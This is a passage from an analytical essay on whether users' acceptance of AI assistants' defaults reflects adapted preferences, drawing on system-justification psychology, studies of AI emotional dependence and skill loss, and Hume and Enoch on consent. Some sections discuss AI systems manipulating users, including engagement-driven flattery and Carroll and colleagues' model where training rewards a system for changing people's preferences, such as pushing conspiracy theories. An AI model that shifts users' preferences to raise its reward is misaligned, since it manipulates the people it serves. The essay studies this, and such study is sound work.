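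The women might instead have assumed that a country must be fair if people find it hard to leave. To test this, Laurin told half of another 62 Canadian women that Canada would become hard to leave and the other half that Germany would, then asked them to explain a pay gap in one of the two countries. If the women had been making a general assumption about countries, the report about Germany should have made the German pay gap seem fairer. But only the report about Canada made a reliable difference, and only to how women explained the Canadian gap.

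*Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo* (Laurin, Shepherd and Kay, 2010) reports three experiments on whether people defend systems they cannot leave. In one, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System Are Likely to Defend the Status Quo*, 28 Canadian women read about emigration and then about the pay gap. These are probably the same 28 women as in Laurin's thesis, so the two reports shouldn't count as separate evidence. The last experiment had a similar result with the participants' university in place of their country. It is the closest of the three to the case of AI, because students can leave a university, though with some difficulty.

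The small samples are a serious weakness. With about 14 women in each group, a difference has to reach roughly 0.8 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The difference in the first row of the table was about 1. If the true effect were 0.4, a result from an experiment of this size would be significant only if it overestimated the effect at least twofold. The results are better evidence that feeling stuck can change people's views than of how much it changes them.

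### Needing the people in charge

People can also be tied to an authority because they need what it provides. Van der Toorn, Tyler and Jost (2011), in *More than fair*, made some participants more dependent on an authority than others. Everyone's outcomes were identical, but the more dependent participants judged theirs to be more favourable because they saw the authority as more legitimate.

*A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification* (van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues, 2015) found that, in a nationally representative sample of American employees, people who depended more on their job financially saw their supervisor as more legitimate. This is only a correlation, and the cause could run the other way. An employee who respects her supervisor may turn down other offers and so become more dependent on the job. But the researchers also ran experiments that prompted people to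 feel powerless. According to a summary by Leiden University, this made people more inclined to justify their society, even after they had read explanations of race, class and gender disparities that challenged it.

A much larger experiment found the opposite. In *Fairness matters when responding to disasters*, 2,677 people in the Netherlands, France, Poland, Ukraine and Russia read about a government distributing aid after a flood. They saw the government as more legitimate if it shared the aid fairly, followed fair procedures or gave them something, but less legitimate if they depended on it. The flood was hypothetical, and people who really needed the aid might have reacted differently, but the same objection applies to Laurin's report on emigration. This experiment also had nearly a hundred times as many participants as the one with 28 women.

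A stronger version of system justification theory holds that the people who do worst under a system may be especially motivated to defend it. Laurin told the Association for Psychological Science that this might be true of the poor, who often can't afford to leave. *The New State That We Are Building* reports mostly the opposite in Hungary, where better-off people were more likely to justify the system, although poor voters for Fidesz, the ruling party, justified it more than well-off opposition voters did. Perhaps these poor voters approved because their party was in power, in which case their approval had little to do with being unable to leave.

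### The day a rule takes effect

Laurin's later paper, *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), reports three field studies of real changes: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and the start of Donald Trump's presidency. She preregistered one of the studies, recording her plan before collecting the data. People knew that each change was coming, yet they viewed it more favourably once it had taken effect than shortly before. Laurin's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, is that people start "twisting our perceptions to make ourselves feel better".

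Learning could explain some of the change. A San Franciscan who dreaded the bottle ban might have discovered on the first morning that it hardly affected her. But people had little time to learn, so this explanation is less plausible than it would be after a year. The size of the effect also seems to depend on the issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade, but that the Court's decision to legalise same-sex marriage changed attitudes less.

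If AI users respond similarly, a developer will find a new default more popular just after introducing it than just before, even if nobody has learned anything about it. The developer could avoid being misled by also surveying users who haven't received the new default yet.

### Restrictions that make people want more

People sometimes want an option more when they learn they cannot have it. Psychologists call this reactance, and it is the opposite of the fox's sour grapes. In a 1966 experiment, people who learned that they could not choose a record as a gift rated it as much more desirable.

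Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people's reaction to a restriction depends on whether it seems final. They had 76 students read that lower speed limits would make cities safer. Some also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. Others read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who read nothing about a law, those told it was certain liked lower limits more, and those told it still needed a vote liked them less. Both effects came from students who often drove in the city.

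In a second experiment, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving. Those who thought the ban was certain said using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them. Those who thought officials might still vote it down said it mattered more, even if they had read that this was very unlikely. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India. As with the pay gap in Germany, people seem to have been responding to a restriction on themselves, not just judging whether bans are sensible.

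This result is hard to reconcile with the one on tuition fees. Students told that a large fee rise was 80% likely disliked it less than those told it was 20% likely, yet the Americans who thought a phone ban was very likely resisted it. The comparison groups may explain some of this difference. Kay and colleagues did not include a group given no forecast, so the students in the 80% group may have disliked the rise more than they would have without a forecast. It may also matter that a ban takes away a freedom, while a fee rise only costs money.

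People may not come to approve of a restriction, even a final one, if it is bad enough. The Association for Psychological Science's *No Exit* points out that when the Soviet Union refused exit visas to Jewish citizens, many of them formed dissident groups and attacked the whole system. Laurin and colleagues also expect some restrictions to be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalise.

The theory has so many possible exceptions that it can fit almost anything. A critic can say that users who accept a default saw it as final and that users who protest did not. To test the theory on AI users, a researcher would have to ask them how final a default seems before finding out whether they like it.

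### Choices that only reveal a preference

Research on rationalisation also builds on an older experiment about choice. A person rates several items, chooses between two that she rated about equally, and then rates them all again. She usually rates the item she chose higher than before and the one she rejected lower. Psychologists took this to mean that people persuade themselves that they chose well.

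In 2010 the economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen argued that the ratings could move apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman's true liking for one record is 7 and for another 5, but her ratings vary a little from day to day and she happens to give both a 6. When she has to choose, she takes the record she really likes more. The next time she rates them, she will on average give them 7 and 5. The gap has grown from 0 to 2, although her choice only revealed a preference she already had.

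Chen and Risen proposed a comparison group of people who rate everything twice before they choose. If the gap between their ratings of the item they later choose and the one they later reject also grows, the choice can't have caused it, because they hadn't made it yet. Experiments with this kind of control have generally found that choosing still affects preferences, but less than the older experiments implied.

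The experiments on elections, fees and emigration avoid this problem because the researchers randomly assigned what each person read, but a developer's data on its users is still subject to it. Suppose 100 people start using an assistant, and half rate it 8 out of 10 and half rate it 4, for an average of 6. If 30 of the dissatisfied users leave over the year, the average rises to about 6.9, although nobody has changed their mind. A critic could mistake the rise for adaptation, and the developer could mistake it for users discovering how good the product is.

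### Which AI defaults would seem final?

The experiments on restrictions suggest that people who care about an AI default are most likely to come to approve of it if they think it will never change. OpenAI's root rules and Anthropic's hard constraints come closest to being permanent, since nobody outside the companies can alter them. Political neutrality is less fixed, because a user can often turn it off with an instruction. Developers also revise their defaults every few months, so even a user who can't change one has some reason to hope that the company will. The experiments therefore suggest that users who dislike a default and know it could change will tend to resist it.

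A default will produce neither reaction in someone who doesn't know about it. If Kay and colleagues are right, people also won't rationalise a default they don't care about, and most users probably don't care about most defaults. Rationalisation therefore probably explains little of the satisfaction that ChatGPT's users report, especially since they can leave, as many did in early 2026.

The politics teacher is a better candidate because she cared about the default, knew about it and could not change it at work. If the school had told her it had signed a five-year contract, she would probably have started to see merits in neutrality. If it had promised to review the setting next term, she might have wanted the arguing assistant even more.

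It is uncertain how well results about countries apply even to the teacher. The women in Laurin's experiments defended a pay gap that could cost them money. The men, whom the gap didn't harm, had no need to defend it and did not defend it any more strongly. A neutral assistant is at worst an inconvenience to the teacher, so her motive to defend it should be weak. National loyalty does not seem to explain the difference between the two cases. In Laurin's pilot test, people who read that Canada was hard to leave did not identify with it more strongly than people who read that it was easy to leave.

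The experiments were also much shorter than the teacher's year with the assistant. Participants read a few paragraphs and answered questions soon afterwards. Over a year, a small change in attitude could grow into a settled preference, or it could wear off as the assistant kept annoying her.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmer manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

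The people who protested the removal of GPT-4o in August had not adapted their preferences. They still preferred it and said so. Laurin and colleagues would have predicted resistance, since the company could easily restore a model it had just removed. But the protest isn't evidence of reactance in particular, because people who had liked GPT-4o all along had good reason to complain if they thought complaining might work, as it did. Evidence of reactance would have to show that they wanted the model more after losing it than before.

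The protest is also very weak evidence of what other users thought. A user who decided after the withdrawal that GPT-4o had been too flattering anyway would have had nothing to complain about, whether she was rationalising or had tried GPT-5 and found she preferred a plainer style. Others would have stayed quiet because they never noticed the change.

The second withdrawal is a useful comparison because it probably seemed more final. If finality matters, people who wanted GPT-4o back after it was withdrawn in August should have begun to think less of it after February, without learning anything new about it. A researcher could have tested this by asking the same users to rate it before August and after each withdrawal, and by keeping track of anyone who left ChatGPT. Otherwise, the users who missed GPT-4o most might have dropped out of the sample, and those who remained would seem to have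 got over it.

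## How does dependence on AI change what its users want?

Using an AI assistant every day can change what a person wants even if nobody takes an option away from her. She may get used to it, or lose the skill or confidence to do without it, or its answers may lead her to want something she didn't want before. Only some of these changes are adaptation in Elster's sense.

Much of the recent research concerns emotional support, not AI defaults on questions of value, but it is still useful because the researchers asked people what they wanted both before and after using AI.

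### Getting used to confiding in AI

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 944 people in the United States. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their preference, to exchange messages for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to a chatbot chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference also appeared among people who had originally asked for a person.

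Most of the gap between these figures seems to come from people who tried a human listener and decided they would like another, rather than from people who became keener on chatbots after five minutes with one. Based on the published group sizes, 67.7% of the people who talked to a chatbot had asked for one, and their preference for AI rose by only about 2 points. Of those who talked to a person, 62.2% had asked for a chatbot, and that share fell by about 17 points. The comparison is rough because the later question was about a future experience.

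They had apparently expected to be uncomfortable. After the conversation, they rated their human partner as about one standard deviation less judgemental than they had predicted, though no more supportive. People who talked to a chatbot also raised their opinion of it, mainly of how much support it could give. This looks like learning, because both kinds of listener were still available and the participants had some new evidence, even if five minutes with one stranger is not much.

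A person who confides only in AI gets evidence about only one of her options. She may learn that the chatbot responds kindly and never find out that other people would judge her less than she fears. Her ranking of the two could then be wrong even though everything she has learned is true.

The same paper describes a longer trial, which the researchers ran with OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned some people personal topics and others non-personal ones, and let the rest talk about anything. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk to AI about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human.

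| Daily conversations | Would choose AI: before → after | Would choose a human: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Familiarity with ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation, because the people who discussed non-personal topics hardly changed. Those who talked about themselves may have learned that ChatGPT was good at this, or they may have formed a habit of confiding in it, and the trial can't separate the two. The groups also started at different levels, although the analysis adjusted for that. Some of the 2,539 people who originally enrolled may have dropped out because they disliked the daily conversations. The trial recorded only whom participants said they would choose, not whom they actually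 turned to. At the end, most people in every group still said they would choose a human.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that people often start confiding in AI by accident. Someone who asks for help with a tense email mentions how angry she is with a colleague, the assistant responds sympathetically, and the conversation moves on from the email. They cite an analysis of a Reddit community about AI companions, which suggests that many members had not been looking for one. For the claim that such encounters then change people's preferences, their main evidence is the same 28-day trial, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate support. (They give the changes among people who discussed personal topics as 10.3% and 11.6%, but these are percentage points.)

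They also point out that friends are often unavailable late at night or just after a quarrel, which brings the case closer to sour grapes. If a woman turns to ChatGPT at 2 a.m. because her friends are asleep and finds that it helps, their absence explains why she tried it but not why she likes it. Her preference would be adaptive if she decided, only because her friends had been unavailable, that friends are no use for this kind of problem.

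People who start confiding in an assistant also encounter defaults they didn't seek. The woman with the email may later ask whether to leave her husband, and OpenAI wants ChatGPT to let users make that kind of decision themselves. She may come to like this treatment without realising that a company chose it.

### Losing the ability to do without it

In the summer of 2025, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 290 chatbot users in the United States, aged 18 to 25, for *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026). Of these users, 74 agreed that they felt dependent on chatbots. The dependent group typically used chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week. Session length did not differ significantly between the two groups.

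Some of the 74 respondents had handed decisions as well as chores to chatbots, from where to eat to questions about work and health. One felt a need to consult a chatbot before deciding anything. A programmer who now mostly reviewed chatbot-written code noticed their own coding getting worse. Another respondent wrote, "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot", despite knowing they could learn new things without one.

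These accounts show how dependence feels to some people, but not how common it is or how much skill they have lost. The sample was not representative, and nobody tested the respondents' abilities. Those who called themselves dependent also tended to disagree with the statements in questionnaires on AI dependence. Milton and colleagues think the questionnaires borrow so heavily from addiction research that they may miss what the respondents meant.

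The respondents were also describing chatbots in general. Someone who can't plan her week without AI may be able to plan it equally well with ChatGPT or Claude. She depends on AI but can still choose between providers' defaults where they differ.

There is some more direct evidence that people lose skills. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After several months of routinely using AI, the doctors found fewer precancerous growths when working without it than they had before. Margondai and colleagues call the wider evidence "convergent rather than conclusive", partly because several of the studies show only correlations.

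They use this evidence to motivate a theory of "autonomy surrender". Each time a person lets AI do a task, she practises it less, and her skill fades without her noticing. Beyond some threshold, she finds it much harder to take the task back. In the final stage, which they call preference inversion, she experiences her dependence as something she wants. A case counts as preference inversion only if she prefers to go on delegating, can no longer do the task adequately by herself, and discounts or denies the loss. If she still has the skill, or recognises what she has given up, she may simply be delegating sensibly.

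The theory's proponents acknowledge that it needs testing. They predict that a person's unaided performance holds up for a while and then drops sharply, and they say a steady decline would refute the threshold. Researchers would have to follow individuals rather than group averages to find out. If ten people each lost a skill suddenly, one a month for ten months, the average would fall steadily even though nobody had declined gradually.

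Milton and colleagues' respondents are poor examples of preference inversion. The programmer who saw their skills declining did not deny the loss. But asking people in a survey whether they feel dependent is a poor way to find those who do deny it, because they would probably answer no, just like people who had lost nothing.

Preference inversion isn't quite the same as an adaptive preference either. A person who has forgotten how to write a good speech has lost the option of writing one. If she now prefers the assistant's speech to a bad one of her own, she is choosing the better of the options she has left. By Enoch's test, her preference is adaptive only if she would choose the assistant's speech even if she could still write a good one. The three conditions for preference inversion don't distinguish these two cases.

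The most important skill for assessing AI defaults is judging questions of value. The politics teacher's pupils might rely on a neutral assistant for years to supply the objections to every argument. If they became worse at thinking of objections themselves, they would also be less likely to notice when the assistant left one out. They might then approve of the default partly because it had weakened their ability to assess it. This extends the theory, since the accounts of dependence are mostly about schoolwork, code, everyday decisions and feelings, and barely cover judgments of value.

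### When the answers change what people want

An assistant's answers can also change a person's preferences directly. If good evidence in an answer changes her mind, she has learned something. If a developer made the assistant flatter her so that she would keep coming back, that would be manipulation, and perhaps covert in Colburn's sense.

In the 28-day trial, people whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to choose AI at the end. Each additional standard deviation of validation was associated with roughly twice the odds, after adjusting for initial preferences. But people who shared more of their problems were also more likely to choose AI, and sharing a problem tends to prompt a sympathetic answer. The researchers did not vary how much ChatGPT validated people, so the trial doesn't show that validation caused the change.

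Milton and colleagues asked about 15 features of chatbots' design, and only validation clearly distinguished people who felt dependent from those who didn't. Those who felt dependent said validation somewhat increased their use, while the others said it had little effect. This again is a correlation. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi and colleagues go further and blame companies' incentive to maximise engagement for making assistants more flattering, but they rely on other people's research. Even if they are right, a developer could produce flattery without intending to, by rewarding whatever kept users talking.

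Ji (2026) examines larger decisions, such as choosing a career, in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*. Ji starts from a distinction made by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person opts when she faces a life-changing choice as her own, aware of the lives she is giving up. She drifts when circumstances or inertia carry her into a new life, and converts when something coerces her into new values. Ji argues that AI can make drifting or converting look like opting. A student who asks an assistant for suitable careers and picks one from its ranked list seems to have chosen freely, but the list may already have determined which futures she considers realistic.

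Ji makes a philosophical argument and doesn't measure how often this happens. Parents and careers advisers also influence which futures seem realistic, so the argument needs a way to distinguish guidance that weakens a person's ability to choose from guidance that helps her develop it.

Ji's student differs from Elster's fox because she may have many options. If the list omits a career she has never thought of, that career is outside her feasible set, but she had no earlier preference for it that could be reversed. The argument also applies less well to most AI defaults. People presumably often gradually come to like a chatty assistant, and it does them no harm.

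### How a default could seem to confirm itself

If using an assistant changes what people want from it, a developer that learns from its users' ratings may mistake its own influence for independent support. The loop would work like this:

1. A developer releases an assistant with a particular default.
2. Some users who disliked the default come to prefer it.
3. They give higher ratings to answers that follow it.
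4. The developer trains the next model on those ratings, which preserves or strengthens the default.
5. More users get used to the default, and their ratings seem to show that the developer was right.

In an invented example, 40 out of 100 users initially want a neutral assistant and 60 want one that argues. The developer gives them all the neutral one. Each month, a tenth of those who still want the assistant that argues come to prefer the neutral one, without learning anything new. After a year, about 83 prefer the neutral one. If the developer had given everyone the assistant that argues, and preferences had shifted at the same rate, about 89 would prefer that one. In either case, the developer could cite the support of a large majority of users, even though nobody had tried to influence them.

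Some experimental evidence supports the second step for confiding in AI, but none supports it for political neutrality. OpenAI has said that it changed ChatGPT's tone and thinking time in response to users' preferences, which is some evidence that those preferences reach the defaults. Ratings may have much less effect on a written rule, such as neutrality on contested questions. The 28-day trial can't show whether the steps connect, because it ended with a questionnaire and did not track whether its participants' ratings affected a later model. It is therefore a conjecture that even one default on a question of value has gone through the whole loop.

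The loop could also break at the third step if the developer's ratings come from paid raters who seldom use the assistant themselves, since they may not have adapted to it.

### When the reward depends on the person

The loop above needs no more than a default and some adaptable users. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, identify a further problem, which is that training can reward a system for changing people. In a standard model of machine decision-making, a fixed reward function scores each of the system's actions, and training looks for the behaviour with the highest total score. Carroll and colleagues let the reward depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. In its simplest form, their model has two parts:

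θₜ₊₁ depends on θₜ and aₜ

Total reward = R(a₀; θ₀) + R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + …

Here aₜ is the system's action at time t, and R(aₜ; θₜ) is the score that the person, as she is at that time, would give it. Each action earns a score now and also affects the person who will give the next score.

In their example, a man called Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first time the system shows him one, he scores it at −100. But seeing it makes him a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. Over three rounds, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. With three or more rounds, the system scores highest by showing Bob conspiracy theories every time, even though he objected to them at first.

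Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this structure, because each click comes from the user as she is at the time. This shows that the systems have an incentive to change their users, but not that any particular system has done so. A system may never learn a strategy that increases clicks only later. Developers can reduce the incentive by rewarding only short-term results, though Carroll and colleagues warn that this can create incentives for other kinds of influence.

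One obvious remedy, scoring everything by the preferences a person started with, can lock those preferences in. If a man endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot, a chatbot that optimises for his original preferences may keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many situations.

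The model's scores also can't be used to distinguish learning from adaptation, because a user who changed her mind on good evidence could have the same scores as one who merely stopped minding. Carroll and colleagues make a related point about Bob, showing that the influence can seem welcome if the story changes but the mathematics stays the same. Whether a change is objectionable depends on facts about the person that the scores don't include.

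### Limiting how far an AI system changes people

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on this model. They treat influence on people's preferences as unavoidable and try to limit it. They represent beliefs separately from preferences, which makes it easier to describe learning. They propose five constraints. A system should avoid setting a person's short-term wants against her deeper values, and it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. It should limit how far and how fast it changes her preferences, keep her options open when it is unclear what she wants, and leave her with a result she endorses on reflection.

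The last constraint would not catch adaptation, because Kanwal and Tran assess endorsement from the preferences a person has at the end. The fox would pass, since he ends up content to go without the grapes. The constraint on influence is more useful here. Part of it can be written as:

Σₜ d(θₜ with the system, θₜ with the baseline) ≤ B

At each point in time, d measures the distance between the preferences a person is expected to have with the system and those she would be expected to have under some baseline. The total of these distances must not exceed the limit B.

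The result depends heavily on the baseline. In the invented example, 83 out of 100 users prefer neutrality after a year with the neutral assistant. If 40 would have preferred it with no assistant, the assistant has raised the number by 43. If the baseline is instead a year with the assistant that argues, after which only 11 would prefer neutrality, the difference is 72. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline open and suggest that, in education, it might be a human tutor. They present the proposal as a sketch and have yet to work out most of the measurements. They also accept that changing people's preferences can be right, for example when someone is addicted.

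In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated and agreed on by the people it affects, rather than users' preferences. A developer could not then justify a neutral default by users' ratings alone, and would need agreement that neutrality is right for an assistant. This would weaken the loop in which defaults shape the preferences used to justify them, but might not break it, because the people negotiating may have used neutral assistants for years and could still hold preferences they formed that way.

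## Should adapted acceptance count for less?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that the people affected have agreed on. Some of those people may have come to like neutral assistants only because they had nothing else to use, and a critic could say that their agreement should carry less weight for that reason. The critic's argument, which is a reconstruction, runs as follows:

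1. People's acceptance of a default supports the developer's right to set it because it expresses their own judgement.
2. If people formed a preference because an option was missing, it does not express their own judgement.
3. Some acceptance of AI defaults rests on preferences that people formed in this way.
4. Therefore, that part of the acceptance gives the developer less support.

Ruan (2026) makes a related argument about welfare in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*. Economists often treat people's choices as evidence of what is good for them. Ruan thinks this evidence will become less reliable if advanced AI systems satisfy wants they helped create, and would also ask whether people have meaningful options, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their aims. But a developer could make its users better off without having any right to decide for them, so the argument about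 legitimacy needs separate premises.

The third premise is the easiest to accept, because it requires only that some people have adapted. The politics teacher may be one of them. Nobody has measured how many others there are, and the experiments on elections, fees and emigration give little reason to think adaptation explains most users' satisfaction. A critic who wants to discount users' acceptance heavily would need a much stronger premise.

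### Consent on board a ship

The philosopher David Hume's *Of the Original Contract* (1748) attacked the theory that governments get their authority from the consent of the governed. Hardly anyone remembers giving such consent, so its defenders could say that people consent tacitly by staying in the country. Hume replied that a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages has no real choice about staying. He argued that one might as well say that a man carried onto a ship asleep "freely consents to the dominion of the master" by staying aboard, when he would drown if he left.

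The man would drown if he left the ship, so his staying aboard is no evidence of what he thinks of the captain. Most AI consumers are freer than he is. Those who deleted ChatGPT in early 2026, for example, had several other assistants to choose from. The teacher has less choice than they do during lessons, though she risks only an awkward conversation with her employer.

Adaptation becomes relevant if the passenger grows fond of the captain. Hume describes a similar change in how people see a ruler. When a new ruler seizes power, people obey him mainly out of fear, but over the years they get used to his family and come to regard it as lawful. Hume points out that they then consent willingly because they think long possession has given the ruler a right to govern, so they don't suppose that the right came from their consent. A user might likewise accept ChatGPT's defaults because she assumes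 that a company may decide how its own product behaves. She may be correct, but OpenAI could not cite her acceptance as proof of that assumption, because her acceptance depends on it.

Hume also thinks that people can consent tacitly only if they believe the matter depends on their choice. When England changed its line of succession in the revolution of 1688, a majority of seven hundred people decided for nearly ten million. Hume does not doubt that most of the ten million accepted the change willingly, but they had no say in it. His truest example of tacit consent is a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. The equivalent for AI would be reading several companies' published defaults before picking an assistant, which hardly anyone does.

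Hume still thought that governments had authority. He called consent the best foundation a government could have, but thought it so rare that governments must usually rest on society's need for order instead. An AI developer could similarly argue that somebody has to choose the defaults, and defend its choices by showing that it publishes its rules, obeys the law and corrects its mistakes. Discounting users' acceptance would then do little to weaken its case. But the developer would have given up acceptance as a justification, and the need for somebody to set the defaults does not show that this developer should be the one to do it.

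Enoch offers a different reason to doubt the first premise. He thinks consent matters because it is valuable for people to shape their own lives, and he distinguishes two values in this: living by one's own deep commitments, which he calls nonalienation, and having the last word on a matter, which is sovereignty. If the school imposed on the teacher exactly the assistant that her principles favour, without asking her, it would act in line with her commitments but ignore her sovereignty. Conversely, a person whose preference is not fully her own can still have the last word on whether to act on it. Acceptance can therefore count for something even when it does not express a person's own judgement, and the first premise covers only part of its value.

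### When injustice shapes a preference

Enoch also accepts only part of the second premise. He thinks that adapting to a missing option is often irrational in one respect, but that it does not by itself make a preference any less the person's own, so the fox's new preference is suspect but still his. Enoch then changes the story so that the fox was entitled to the grapes and could easily have reached them, but Aesop took them away because he needed a fable. If the fox stops wanting them as a result, his preference is no longer fully autonomous, although his thoughts and feelings may be the same in both versions.

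Enoch argues that a preference is less than fully autonomous if an injustice towards the person who holds it helped to shape it in the appropriate way. His main example is a woman in a strongly patriarchal community who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She approves of this, and none of her other values conflicts with it, so a test based only on inner conflict would not identify a problem. Enoch thinks her wholehearted approval may only show how deeply she is oppressed.

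On his account, the problem is how she came to have her preference, not what she prefers. Another woman might make the same sacrifice out of love, in a place where nobody expected it of her, and her choice would be her own. If someone used unjust means to improve a person's preferences, the new preferences would be better but still not fully the person's own. By this reasoning, even a developer with an excellent default could not rely on approval that it had won by wronging its users.

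The words "in the appropriate way" exclude some cases. Enoch imagines a kidnapper holding him for years in a room with a piano and not much else. He comes to love playing, and still does after his release. The kidnapping helped cause this preference, but Enoch does not think that makes it any less his own, because the injustice of his confinement has nothing to do with why he likes the piano. He admits he cannot say exactly which causal connections count and relies on our ability to recognise the ones that don't.

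Autonomy also comes in degrees. Other things being equal, a preference is less autonomous when the injustice that shaped it was more serious or played a larger part relative to other causes, but Enoch offers no scale for measuring either factor.

Enoch shows why this matters with the example of the teenager who gave up composing for philosophy. Suppose she lets a friend take her musical instruments. If she changed her mind only because she lacked the talent, her permission is valid and the friend is not a thief. But if she changed it because someone had lied to her about her prospects, her permission may not be fully valid. He thinks this is true whoever told the lie, although a friend who didn't know about it may not be to blame.

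So on Enoch's account, adaptation weakens a person's permission only if someone has wronged them. But an adapted preference is poor evidence that the default is good, because the absence of an option shows nothing about its merits, whoever removed it. Developers treat acceptance both as evidence and as permission. When OpenAI cites user feedback to explain a change of tone, it treats users' reactions as evidence that the change is an improvement. A developer who says that dissatisfied users could have left treats staying as a kind of permission.

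### A lawful lead, excluded rivals and an employer's choice

Enoch's condition has different implications depending on how AI users came to have few alternatives, though he does not discuss technology companies.

Suppose first that a company builds the best assistant and wins most of the market, and its smaller rivals close for lack of users. One of its customers once wanted an assistant that argues, but stopped wanting one because nobody sells it any more. Nobody has wronged her, so she is like the original fox. Her contentment is weak evidence for neutrality, but she has still freely agreed to use the product. A critic might reply that people are entitled to a say in any system that influences public debate, whatever the law allows, and that the company wronged her by giving her none. Enoch's condition can't settle that dispute because it depends on a separate theory of justice.

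Meta's ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp may be unlawful exclusion, but the European Commission has yet to rule on the merits. If its final decision goes against Meta, the excluded companies would be the most obvious victims, but competition law also protects consumers' choices. A woman who used ChatGPT only through WhatsApp, did not know how else to reach it, and came to prefer Meta AI after the ban could therefore reasonably claim that Meta wronged her too.

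Whether this makes her preference count for less depends on how it changed. If she lost interest in ChatGPT because Meta had removed it, she is like Aesop's fox, who lost interest in the grapes because he couldn't reach them. If she used Meta AI for a few months and found it helpful with recipes, she is more like the pianist, since the ban explains how she came to use the assistant but not why she likes it. Even in the first case, a few months with one assistant in one app is a minor injustice compared with the hungry woman's, so her preference should be discounted only slightly.

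Letting Meta cite her approval raises a separate objection. A kidnapper could not defend himself by pointing out that his prisoner had learned to love the piano, even though the love was entirely the prisoner's own. Similarly, a company that had unlawfully excluded its rivals could not fairly justify this by citing its customers' satisfaction, however genuine.

An employer is usually entitled to choose the tools its staff use. The school therefore does the politics teacher no injustice by licensing a neutral assistant, unless it owed her a say, for instance because it had promised to consult staff about teaching materials. Breaking that promise would be a fairly small wrong, committed by the school rather than the developer. If Enoch is right about the lie, that wrong could still slightly weaken the force of her acceptance.

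In a more serious hypothetical case, a warehouse company gives its workers an assistant and instructs it to discourage questions about overtime pay that the company legally owes them. After a year, some workers have come to think such questions are petty. The company has done these particular workers a substantial wrong, which led directly to the attitude that makes them accept the default.

| Situation | Did someone wrong the user? | Is her permission weaker? | Is her approval weaker evidence? |
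|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful lead, and she stopped wanting what nobody sells | No | No | Yes |
| Unlawful ban, and she stopped wanting what she had lost | Probably | Slightly | Yes |
| Unlawful ban, and she learned to like what was left | Probably | No, but the company can't fairly cite it | No |
| School chose the assistant, and she adapted | Only if it owed her a say | At most slightly | Yes |
| Assistant discouraged claims for unpaid wages | Yes, seriously | Yes, greatly | Yes |

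Giving adapted acceptance less weight does not give anyone permission to overrule these users. Enoch insists that a lack of autonomy is never in itself a reason to interfere with a person's choice. It removes one reason for leaving her alone, but others remain, since interference often fails or does damage of its own, and her sovereignty is still at stake. A regulator who took the neutral assistant away from the teacher because she had only adapted to it would be denying her the last word on something she uses every day. Enoch leaves the question of how much sovereignty weighs against other considerations for later work.

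Users also consent to less than a developer might like. Enoch treats consent as a choice of one thing rather than another. A woman who chooses philosophy over law has not agreed that someone may keep her out of music. Similarly, a user who prefers a neutral assistant to having none has not agreed to a market in which every assistant is neutral.

### How large should the discount be?

Suppose 70% of users approve of a default, and 40% of those who approve have adapted. The adapted approval then amounts to 28% of all users, and the rest to 42%. If a user's adapted approval has weight w, where 0 means that it counts for nothing and 1 that it counts in full, the default's support is:

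Support = 42% + w × 28%

Support falls to 42% if adapted approval counts for nothing, and is 56% if it has half weight. A critic could instead shift the burden of proof, which gives no support figure but requires a developer who wants to rely on its users' approval to show that enough of it is the users' own.

Giving adapted approval no weight is hard to reconcile with Enoch's claims about degrees and sovereignty. Giving it half weight is compatible with both, but the theory gives no specific reason to choose one half. The choice of weight can matter a great deal, since support in this example passes 50% when w exceeds about 0.29. A single weight would also treat the customer of a lawful market leader and the warehouse worker alike.

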